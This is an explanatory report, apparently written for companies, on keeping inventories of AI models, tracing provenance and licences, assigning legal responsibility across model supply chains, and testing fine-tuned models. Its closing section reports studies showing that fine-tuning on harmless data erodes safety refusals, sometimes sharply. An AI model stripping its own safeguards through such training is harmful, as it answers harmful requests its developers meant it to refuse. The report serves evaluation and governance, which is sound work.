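A company can start with its own code, using the method from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), which would work just as well inside a company as it did on public programs. To find out which programs used which models, the researchers searched for each model's full name, then analysed the matching files to see whether the program loaded the model or only mentioned it, for example in a comment. The names appeared in 194,674 projects, but about one in seven of these only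 mentioned a model, leaving 167,959 that used one.

A code search won't find a model that staff use through another company's software. Invoices from AI suppliers help identify these models, and so does the company's own network traffic, because requests to a rented model often contain the model's name. A company can check past use this way only if it has kept records. A third of the banks in Risk.net's study keep no logs for their generative AI models.

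The company has to ask vendors about the models inside products it buys, and the answers are often poor. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said vendors do very well or extremely well at describing the black-box parts of their models. Even so, 96% of the banks surveyed had not ended a single vendor relationship over such shortcomings in three years.

*Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), suggests putting the demand for disclosure into contracts and procurement rules. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of the outside components in a firm's custom software, and a contract could extend that to models and datasets. If the vendor of the lender's document reader still won't say which model is inside, the lender lists the reader anyway and enters "unknown" as the base model.

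### Filling in an entry

Each model gets an identifier and an owner. The model's name is a poor identifier because different organisations reuse and shorten names. The lender can assign its own code and store it with a hash, a short string computed from the model's file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so the lender can check that the model running today is the one it tested. The owner is a named person who keeps the entry correct and makes sure someone deals with the faults testers find.

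The invented lender's entry for its summariser might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SUM-01 |
| Owner | Head of loan operations, by name |
| Purpose | Writes a one-page account of an application for the loan officer; not for deciding applications or writing to applicants |
| Risk | High, because officers rely on the page when they decide |
| Version | 2.3, in use since 2 November 2026; hashes of the base file and the fine-tuning file |
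| Base model | Open-weight model, with its exact version and download date; the letter writer, LET-01, has the same base |
| Alterations | Low-rank fine-tuning; compute far below the EU's one-third threshold, calculation on file |
| Training data | 9,000 past applications with summaries by loan officers, 2021–2025, names removed |
| Generated data | 1,500 summaries from another open-weight model, named with its version; officers corrected them |
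| Licence | Permissive for the base, with the full text and notices saved beside the weights |
| Prompt | Instruction text P7, unchanged since the last test |
| Upstream models | Document reader, retriever |
| Downstream models | None; a loan officer reads the page |
| Last test | 28 October 2026, on version 2.3 with prompt P7 |
| Unknown | The base model's training data, beyond its developer's public summary |

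The prompt needs its own row because new instructions can change the summaries while the weights and their hash stay the same. The base model's row is probably the most useful, because when someone finds a fault in the base, the lender can see from that row that the letter writer uses it too.

### Model cards and bills of materials

The rows from the base model to the licence form the summariser's provenance record, which covers its base model, training data, licence and the lender's changes. Developers usually publish such information in a model card, a document about a model's uses, performance and risks. Model cards suit human readers, but their formats and contents vary too much for a program to search hundreds of them reliably.

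Software firms solved a similar problem with the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, every firm with such a list can check whether it is affected. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe models and datasets too.

- The current CycloneDX standard is version 1.7, which Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) set out in December 2025. OWASP CycloneDX, the project that maintains it, planned version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December.
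- The stable version of SPDX is 3.0.1. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. The candidate revises the sections on AI and datasets, according to Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*. The project's news page showed no final release by 9 September.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on what such a list should contain. It has 50 fields in seven groups, including 13 for each model and ten for each dataset. A model's fields cover its producer, version, hash, licence, training methods and lineage, meaning the models it came from. The group advises marking a missing value, such as a version number or a hash, as unknown. These fields supplement the general ones for software, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated in July in its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

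Friedman and Leiserson object that the G7 calls its fields "minimum elements" but also says they aren't mandatory, so buyers can't treat them as a minimum requirement. Some fields, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two firms' answers might not be comparable. In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a shorter list. They also distinguish between a model's supplier, the organisation that provided it to the company, and its origin, the organisation that created it. Where a supplier keeps its training data secret, they want this recorded explicitly as a "known unknown".

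This seems the better starting point for a mid-sized company, because a short record with its gaps clearly marked is more useful than 50 fields of vague prose. Both lists deal mainly with what went into the product and contain little about how it behaves in use, although the G7's list has fields for security controls, resistance to attack and operating figures such as uptime.

Software also can't fill in the whole record. Friedman and Leiserson found several companies already selling tools that produce AI bills of materials. A month later, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that no tool automatically fills in the SPDX and CycloneDX fields for a full chain of datasets, models and applications. The tools can gather only what developers have declared, and developers have declared the training data for only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site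 for sharing models and datasets.

### What gets lost between parent and child

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each derived model to its parent to form family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contained 147 models across five generations. The base model had 18 direct children, only two of which had children of their own.

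Models further down these trees have less documentation. Only 67% of models had a model card. Where both parent and child had one, the child's was about half as long on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing wording such as "automatically generated". Derived models also tend to list fewer languages than their parents. A company that copies the base model's card into its own inventory may therefore claim abilities its version doesn't have.

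Licences can also change when one model is derived from another. In 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child links, the child had a different licence from its parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include its terms. When a model derived from a Gemma-licensed parent had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those conditions.

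Developers also drop licence restrictions when they build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 364,917 datasets, 1.6 million models and about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from model to application, the developer replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The team's prototype tool found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts in applications, so developers could have avoided most of these conflicts by choosing a different licence.

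*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. In chains with a declared licence at every link, permissive licences lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every type of licence with stronger conditions lasted less than 7% of the time.

One of the study's examples is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for semantic search that 1,656 applications in the study use. It carries an Apache 2.0 label, but of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require derived works to keep the same terms. The invented lender's retriever could easily be a model like this, and the lender couldn't learn about the problem from the label.

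A model may have the correct licence label but lack the documents that the licence requires. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and keep the work's notices. Jewitt and colleagues audited 4,077 models with permissive licence labels and found that 95.8% lacked the licence text. Among applications using models with complete licence documents, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

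These studies compare labels, and a changed label doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. US courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, so it is often unclear whether a dataset's terms bind the model. *Don't Trust the Label* also covers only popular models with declared training data, whose developers may be more or less careful than others.

Books3 shows why a provenance record needs a dataset's source as well as its licence label. This dataset of 196,640 books circulated under an MIT label, which did not show that the books came from a pirate library. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, a US court held that training on the books was fair use, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

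The lender has less to check than it might seem from these numbers, because a tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a model trained on unlicensed data carries a definite licence. The lender can start with the datasets declared for its base models, looking first for well-known ones such as ImageNet, The Pile and BookCorpus.

### Two companies that left out the name

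Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level" at coding and gave its prices and benchmark scores but, as eWeek reported, didn't say the model was built on Kimi K2.5.

A developer who goes by Fynn worked it out within hours by routing Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. One request contained the identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch.

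VentureBeat reported that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and that Cursor quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The discovery therefore depended on an oversight. If Cursor had given the model a neutral name, as Fynn teasingly suggested, the request would have revealed nothing.

Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Its co-founder Aman Sanger said "it was a miss" not to mention Kimi in the launch post. Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation, and added that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI.

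Moonshot's modified MIT licence allows commercial use but requires large commercial products to display the model's name. VentureBeat thought that Cursor might not have met the attribution requirements at first. Moonshot's statement makes a dispute unlikely, but leaves unclear whether the partnership replaced the licence's terms or whether Moonshot didn't mind.

Cursor has since been open about the base model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, published on the company's site, names Kimi K2.5, and Cursor announced Composer 2.5 as built on the same version of Kimi. But a customer who added Composer 2 to its inventory on launch day would probably have listed Cursor as both supplier and origin, and would have been wrong about the origin.

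Intercom launched Apex, Fin's answering model, a week later and said the company had learned from the backlash against Cursor. It volunteered that Apex had an open-weight base but refused to say which one. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the reasons were competition and a plan to switch base models over time.

The competitive reason has some force, since a rival that knew the base model could copy part of the method. But as VentureBeat pointed out, it is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that base models are becoming a commodity. The plan to switch bases is a reason to disclose more, because each new base brings different training data and possibly a different licence, and customers who aren't told about a switch can't know that their last test is out of date. Fin has named the bases of its summariser and its reranker, so outsiders know more about the origins of those models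 than about the one that writes the answers.

Fin now sells access to Apex, and a buyer can reasonably ask for more information than the public gets. The buyer could ask for the base model's name in confidence, or for advance notice of any change to a different base model. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that suppliers that won't share details could instead provide a formal statement or an outside assessment confirming that the data meets a particular requirement, such as having been collected in line with a privacy law.

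### Models that inherit through data

A model can be trained on another model's output without containing any of its weights. Thinking Machines built its first model, Inkling, from scratch. But in the final phase of training, it used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. An inventory would correctly list Inkling's base model as "none", but it would omit Kimi unless another field covered generated training data.

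The connection between Inkling and Kimi matters because a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs, and because some suppliers restrict which models customers may train on those outputs. Thinking Machines offers Inkling for fine-tuning on Tinker, so a company that adapts it there also gets some of Kimi's influence.

The G7's fields allow for this. A dataset's provenance includes the methods used to create any synthetic data, and a model's lineage includes models used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The lender should record the name and version of the generating model with each batch of generated examples, as its summariser's entry does. This information is difficult to add later because generated text, once mixed into a training set, looks much like any other text.

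### How an inventory goes wrong

An inventory can be wrong for months before anyone notices, because the product runs just as well without it. The errors come to light when someone compares the list with another record:

| What someone notices | What has probably gone wrong |
|---|---|
| An invoice or network log names a model that isn't on the list | A team or vendor added a model without telling anyone |
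| The hash of the running model differs from the listed one | Someone replaced the model and left the old entry in place |
| The last test is older than the current version or prompt | Nobody tested the change |
| The owner has left the company | Nobody is maintaining the entry |
| The licence field is filled in but no licence text is on file | Someone copied the label without checking it |
| No entry contains the word "unknown" | People are guessing, or leaving out awkward fields |

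Deloitte found that large banks report more models as they get better at identifying them, so a growing list can be a sign of improvement. A list that stays the same length while spending on AI rises is more worrying.

A complete list can also fail if nobody acts on it. In ProSight's survey, 42% of respondents said they never validate the AI systems in their separate AI inventory, and another 38% said they do so only sometimes. Listing AI separately can remove it from the routine checks that banks built around their original inventory. The US guidance of April 2026, which excludes generative AI, may make this more likely.

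The invented lender can test its list in a few minutes by having someone from outside the team name the shared base model and ask which parts of the assistant contain it. If the team names only the summariser, the letter writer's entry is incomplete, and the lender would overlook the letter writer if the base model's developer announced a fault.

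## Settling who answers for what

An inventory names the people who look after each model. When the product harms someone, each of them may still have a reasonable excuse, and so may the outside firms that supplied the parts. A company therefore has to decide in advance who puts things right for the customer and who ultimately pays.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official by whether their acts or omissions contributed to the result and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance was no excuse if the official should have known better. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible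 for everything, because a minister may have had little influence on the outcome. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because that can let every individual in it escape blame.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for software. The first was that large programs were already the work of many teams, often with modules from several companies. The other three were that developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. The "as is" licence on a downloaded model is a current example of the last obstacle. One of her remedies was strict liability, which makes a producer pay for the harm a defect causes even if nobody was careless.

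Thompson's officials all worked for the same government, but an AI product can depend on many separate firms, connected by the data that flows between them. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh studied such products in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). Each firm can see its immediate suppliers and customers, but beyond a point that Cobbe and her colleagues call the accountability horizon, it can't tell who is involved or what they do. The invented lender knows the vendor of its document reader, but it probably doesn't know whose base model the vendor used or who labelled the payslips used to train the reader.

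Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why the firm that uses an AI system may not know about a risk in it:

- Another firm in the chain knows about the risk but keeps it confidential.
- The firm that created the risk doesn't know about it either.
- The risk comes from the way several parts interact, so it doesn't exist until somebody puts them together.

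A product made of many models is especially prone to the third problem. The firm that assembles the models is usually the only one that could discover it.

### Splitting responsibility, or giving it all to the seller

Reed and colleagues want regulators to divide responsibility according to each firm's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The firm using the AI would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also have to answer for risks they helped create. Microsoft, which funded the work, is a supplier, so it would benefit from its customers keeping primary responsibility but would also take on some responsibility itself.

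A simpler rule would make the company that offers the product to the public answer for all of it. In the invented example, that company is the lender. Applying the four criteria to three invented faults shows how far the two approaches differ:

| Fault | Who contributed | Who knew | Who had control | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor knew that its reader misreads handwritten payslips and didn't tell the lender | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, with a warning |
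| The shared base model handles some regional job titles badly, and its developer never noticed | Developer and lender | Nobody | Developer over the base, lender over the fine-tuning | Lender, by testing on its own applications |
| The reader leaves an unreadable income blank, as its manual says, and the lender's code turns the blank into zero | Lender, mostly | Nobody | Lender | Lender, with an end-to-end test |

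The lender would bear most of the responsibility for the last two faults under either approach. The approaches differ clearly only on the first, where a supplier withheld something important, so the division Reed and colleagues propose is less radical than it sounds for a product like this one.

Dividing responsibility also makes it harder for the person harmed to get compensation. A refused applicant can't know which supplier contributed what, and if she had to prove it before anyone paid her, most claims would probably fail. If responsibility depends partly on what a firm knew, firms can also benefit from not finding out. Reed and colleagues themselves point out that a firm that monitors carefully produces evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plausibly plead ignorance.

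The simple rule can lead customers to demand information from their suppliers, even though it gives suppliers no direct reason to share what they know. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms that outsource important work to make their suppliers disclose serious problems, cooperate with the regulator and open their premises and data to inspection. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms, according to Reed and colleagues. A mid-sized lender couldn't have negotiated those terms alone, but it can get them because all its competitors have to ask for the same ones.

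Some sellers may be unable to afford full responsibility. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability for whoever deploys a group of AI agents could discourage firms from using them if there is no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are promoting their own system to solve this problem, but the worry is reasonable for a small firm using a model whose developer accepts no liability.

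The simple rule seems best for deciding who answers to the public, and the four criteria for dividing responsibility between the firms. The applicant then has one company to deal with, and that company can pursue a supplier that hid a fault. Lenders and vendors can write most of this into their contracts without waiting for a regulator.

### Who is the provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The provider is the party that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. This includes a company that builds a system only for itself, so the invented lender is both the provider of its assistant and its deployer, the party that uses the system in its work.

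The provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. Before putting the system into service, it assesses whether the system meets these requirements. For credit systems, the provider normally does this assessment itself. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the input data it controls, keep the logs and stop using the system if a serious risk appears.

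If the lender had instead bought a finished assistant, the seller would be the provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's current version of the text, sets out three ways in which that role moves to the buyer:

| What the buyer does | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | The lender sells the assistant to smaller lenders under its own brand |
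| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The lender replaces the credit scorer with one it trained itself |
| Gives another system a new, high-risk purpose | The lender uses a customer-service summariser to judge whether applicants will repay |

A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A seller can therefore plan for some changes in that assessment, such as retraining the scorer every quarter on new repayment records, and those changes won't make anyone a new provider. These rules apply to the whole system and are separate from the compute test for a modified general-purpose model.

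The first provider must then help the new one. Since July 2026 the text has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about the system's known limitations and failures, and enough technical access to test it. But a seller that has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one does not have to provide this help. The lender should check the seller's terms for a sentence to that effect before adapting anything, because it could leave the lender with all the provider's duties but without the seller's documents.

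The lender also needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a component of its high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the lender needs to comply with the Act. The article now lists AI models among these components. The AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing the Act, may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

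This requirement works well for risks that a supplier knows about but hasn't passed on. It helps less with faults that nobody has found, although a right to test the supplier's model may help the lender find them. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also cautions that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. For example, the lender's agreement binds only its vendor, even if the document reader contains a model from a third firm.

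Developers who publish components under a free and open-source licence don't have to sign such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The lender's downloaded retriever is probably exempt because it does only one narrow job. The base model behind the summariser and the letter writer is probably general-purpose, so the lender would still need a written agreement with the model's developer, who may never have heard of the lender. Published terms that describe the model's limits might be enough, but this isn't stated in the article. A lender that wants certainty could obtain the model through a company willing to sign.

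### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them because, according to its preamble, the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems were late.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
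| Systems in certain products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives both dates. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses, so the invented lender has almost a year before the rules for that use apply.

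A system already in service when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. That helps a company with a stable product more than one that keeps replacing its models. The lender could lose the exemption by replacing its scorer in 2028. It would then need documents from suppliers it had chosen years before, and these are easier to ask for when signing the contract.

### What the new Product Liability Directive adds

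The AI Act sets rules for how companies build and run their systems. Compensation comes from other laws, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

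The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Its preamble says that purely financial loss and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own, so a wrongly refused loan falls outside it. The directive matters much more to a company whose chain of models controls something physical.

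Suppose a company sells a home heating controller that combines its own control model with a weather model from a supplier. The weather model predicts a mild night, the controller shuts down the boiler, and the pipes freeze and burst. Under Article 8, the controller's maker is liable if the controller is defective, and the supplier is also liable if a defect in the weather model made it so. If both are liable, Article 12 lets the homeowner claim the whole sum from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other.

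The supplier has a defence if the fault came from the controller's design or its maker's instructions. For example, the weather model might have given an accurate forecast for the nearest city, which the maker then used for a house in the mountains. The maker may also have waived its right to recover from the supplier, which the directive allows when the supplier of a software component is a small business. A company buying models from start-ups should therefore read any such waiver clause carefully.

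The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its product still answers for the result. People are likely to argue over whether a large firm acts commercially when it gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services. Until courts settle this, it would be unwise to count on recovering anything from the developer of a free model.

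The directive also makes it easier for people to sue over products they can't examine. Once a homeowner shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

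A further presumption suits chains of models well. If the case is so complex that proving the defect or its link to the damage is excessively difficult, even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to prove otherwise. A company with good logs and a complete inventory has some chance of doing so. Under these rules, keeping no records in the hope of pleading ignorance makes a company's defence harder.

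A maker remains liable for defects caused by later updates it controls. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a claimant there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Older products stay under the rules based on the 1985 directive. A company that sells in several countries should therefore check the law in each and record when each version of its product went on sale.

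### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US case on a vendor's responsibility for AI is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. *Algorithm as Agent*, a law-review essay (Chang, 2026), reports that he got none of them and that the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers.

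In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Workday argued that it only sold software. US anti-discrimination laws apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand it work they traditionally do themselves, like rejecting applicants. Mobley's complaint alleged that Workday's software went beyond applying the employers' criteria by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley continue with claims that the software had a disparate impact, disadvantaging protected groups whether or not anyone intended it.

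At the hearing, the judge gave Workday an extreme hypothetical example of the many-hands problem, in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and the employers using it don't know that it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge concluded that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

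The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a loan after receiving a score from the agency. The agency could say that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under data protection law if the bank relied on it heavily. Both courts focused on the firm whose output largely determined the decision rather than the firm that formally made it.

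An agent normally works under someone else's control. Chang argues that Workday's customers have enough control for Workday to count as their agent, even though they can't inspect how its tools rank people. They can switch features off, override individual results or end the contract. He would make vendors liable when their tools weigh candidates, but not companies that merely supply a database. By that standard, the supplier of a credit scorer would be much more exposed to liability than the supplier of a document reader. This is only an analogy, because the statutes in *Mobley* don't cover loans. Chang's argument is also one reading of the law, not a settled rule.

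The case has moved on several points this year:

- On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday's lawyers had curated the data, so lawyer–client privilege protected it.
- On 22 June Judge Lin allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that under this law a vendor answers directly for its own part, so its liability doesn't depend on its customers'.
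- In early July Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that the judge had refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling on the age-discrimination claims.
- On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse to let the applicants sue as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday's latest arguments depend partly on its product having several parts. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises the filings, lists three disputed features: one compares a CV with a job advert, another scores how well an application matches the job, and a third finds past applicants. Workday argues that two different companies built these features on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most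 of the people who joined the case.

If the judge accepts this argument, applicants may have to show which feature affected them at which employer, and few could do that from a rejection email. A product made of many models could then be harder to challenge than one large model doing the same work. The argument still has some merit, because a biased matching score wouldn't prove that the search for past applicants was biased too. No court has yet decided whether any of Workday's tools discriminated.

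### Naming owners inside the company

Somebody inside the company has to be responsible for what its models do, because the company can't shift the blame to its software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian ruling that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. After its scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud, the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the country's data protection authority dismissed that argument too.

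The lender should name one owner for the whole assistant and one for each model. A model's owner answers for how well the model performs its own task and warns the other owners before changing it. The document reader needs an owner at the lender even though the vendor built it, because someone has to read the vendor's notices and decide whether to install each new version. One person can own several models but shouldn't be the only person testing them.

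The product owner answers for everything between the models, including the ordinary code that passes data from one to the next. In the invented case of the blank income, the owner of the reader could rightly point to its manual, and the owner of the scorer could show that it scored a zero correctly. The product owner has no such excuse, and so has a reason to test the assembled assistant.

The product owner also needs the power to stop the assistant without first getting permission from the people whose targets depend on it. Otherwise the company has only picked someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The lender's loan officers are most at risk of becoming one, because each signs off dozens of summaries a day and a careless investigation would blame the officer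 who signed and look no further.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of what they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager or ban them from senior posts, but only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Banks that use their own models to calculate their capital must also give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk.

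This is close to Thompson's answer to the problem of many hands, because it judges a named person by what they could reasonably have done. It avoids his objection to blaming whoever is at the top, since a manager who took sensible precautions isn't liable. AI makes "reasonable steps" harder to define. Reed and colleagues quote the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA, which warns that regulators may struggle to identify who was actually responsible for an AI's decision. The lender's product owner can prepare by recording the tests they asked for, the warnings they received and what they did about them.

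### A wrong refusal, worked through

Suppose an applicant asks the invented lender for €40,000 to buy a car, repayable over four years at 4% interest. The instalments would be about €903 a month. She takes home €3,200 a month, so they would use 28% of her income, below the lender's limit of 35%. The document reader misreads her payslip as €2,300, which raises the calculated share to 39%.

No later model catches the mistake. The retriever finds the correct rule, the summariser clearly states the wrong income, and the scorer calculates a high risk from it. The loan officer agrees with the page and refuses the loan. The letter writer gives the applicant's income as the reason, and the checker passes the letter because the figure matches the file. The applicant borrows from another lender at 6% and pays about €1,740 more over the four years.

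The lender must answer to the applicant, whichever model failed. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, it must tell her that her application was refused and, where relevant, that automated processing was involved. She can then ask for a person to explain the assessment, listen to her side and review the decision. Data protection law also entitles her to have the wrong income corrected. In practice, a quick review by someone who checks the original payslip would help her more than a lawsuit.

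To recover her €1,740, she can claim compensation under data protection law if she shows that the lender broke that law and that the breach caused her loss. The lender avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible, which would be difficult because it chose the reader and accepted its output unchecked. In some countries, contract law may also give her a claim. The Product Liability Directive won't help, because her loss is purely financial.

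She has no contract with the reader's vendor. If the vendor processes her documents on its own computers, it may owe her compensation too, but only if it broke its own data protection duties or ignored the lender's instructions. If the lender runs the reader itself, she probably has no claim against the vendor.

What the lender can recover depends on the cause of the refusal and on its ability to prove that cause, which "Tracing a failure and changing a model" covers:

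| Cause | Who owes the applicant | What the lender can recover |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's reader misread a clear payslip | Lender | Damages from the vendor, if the contract promised a level of accuracy and the reader fell short |
| The lender's code turned a blank into zero | Lender | Nothing |
| The shared base model made the summary misleading | Lender | Probably nothing, because the licence offers no warranty |
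| The lender's own scorer was unfair to a protected group | Lender, with possible further claims under equality law | Nothing |

Even in the first row, the contract may limit the vendor's liability to one year's fees. Suppose the fee is €60,000 and the faulty version wrongly refused 400 applicants over six weeks. If each lost €1,740, the lender would owe €696,000 and recover less than 9% of it from the vendor.

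The lender can negotiate better terms only before it signs. It could ask for a promised error rate on payslips like the ones it receives, prompt notice of any known fault, and a liability limit that rises with the number of applications. If the vendor refuses all three, that suggests it has little confidence in its payslip reader. The lender can then budget to cover the whole loss itself, or have a person check the income figure before it rejects any application.

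## Testing each specialised model

The invented lender could have caught its misread payslip before any applicant suffered by testing the document reader on payslips like the ones it receives. Most companies would think to run that test, but they are less likely to check whether fine-tuning has changed how a model behaves outside its job. Those changes can be large, and a test of the job will miss them.

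### Why fine-tuning changes more than the job

Many of the weights that help a language model summarise a loan application also help it answer a question in Korean or refuse to assist with fraud. Fine-tuning for one of these tasks can therefore affect the others, and nothing in the process checks behaviour that the training examples don't cover.

Refusals seem especially easy to disturb. Developers teach them through safety training, usually near the end of a model's development. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reviews research suggesting that this training often affects mainly the first few word fragments of an answer, and that the parts of a model that matter for safety overlap with those that matter for general ability.

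*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether any change to a model's weights would make it less safe, as fine-tuning can. After one round of fine-tuning, a model's rate of unsafe answers rose by 14.1 percentage points. Random changes of the same size to the weights barely moved the rate. The size of the change therefore can't explain the rise, and something the model learned must have contributed.

### Weaker refusals from harmless examples

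The best-known early evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023). Stanford HAI (2024) reports in a policy brief on the paper that fine-tuning on several popular, harmless datasets made models answer harmful requests significantly more often than the base model did.

Newer models have the same weakness, to very different degrees. *SafeTune* (2026) measured 16 fine-tuned versions of four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fifteen of them refused fewer harmful requests than the original, averaged over seven benchmarks:

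| Training examples | Versions tested | Change in refusal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to −5.6 |
| Medicine | 2 | −15.7 and −23.8 |
| Law | 2 | −28.4 and −35.9 |
| General instructions | 4 | −26.4 to −44.2 |
| Programming | 4 | −0.3 to −64.5 |

A company can't predict the likely damage from the subject of the training alone. In the programming row, the same kind of training left one model almost unchanged and nearly eliminated another's refusals. A single model's results can also differ between benchmarks. One medical version refused 79.5% of the requests in one test and 22.1% in another.

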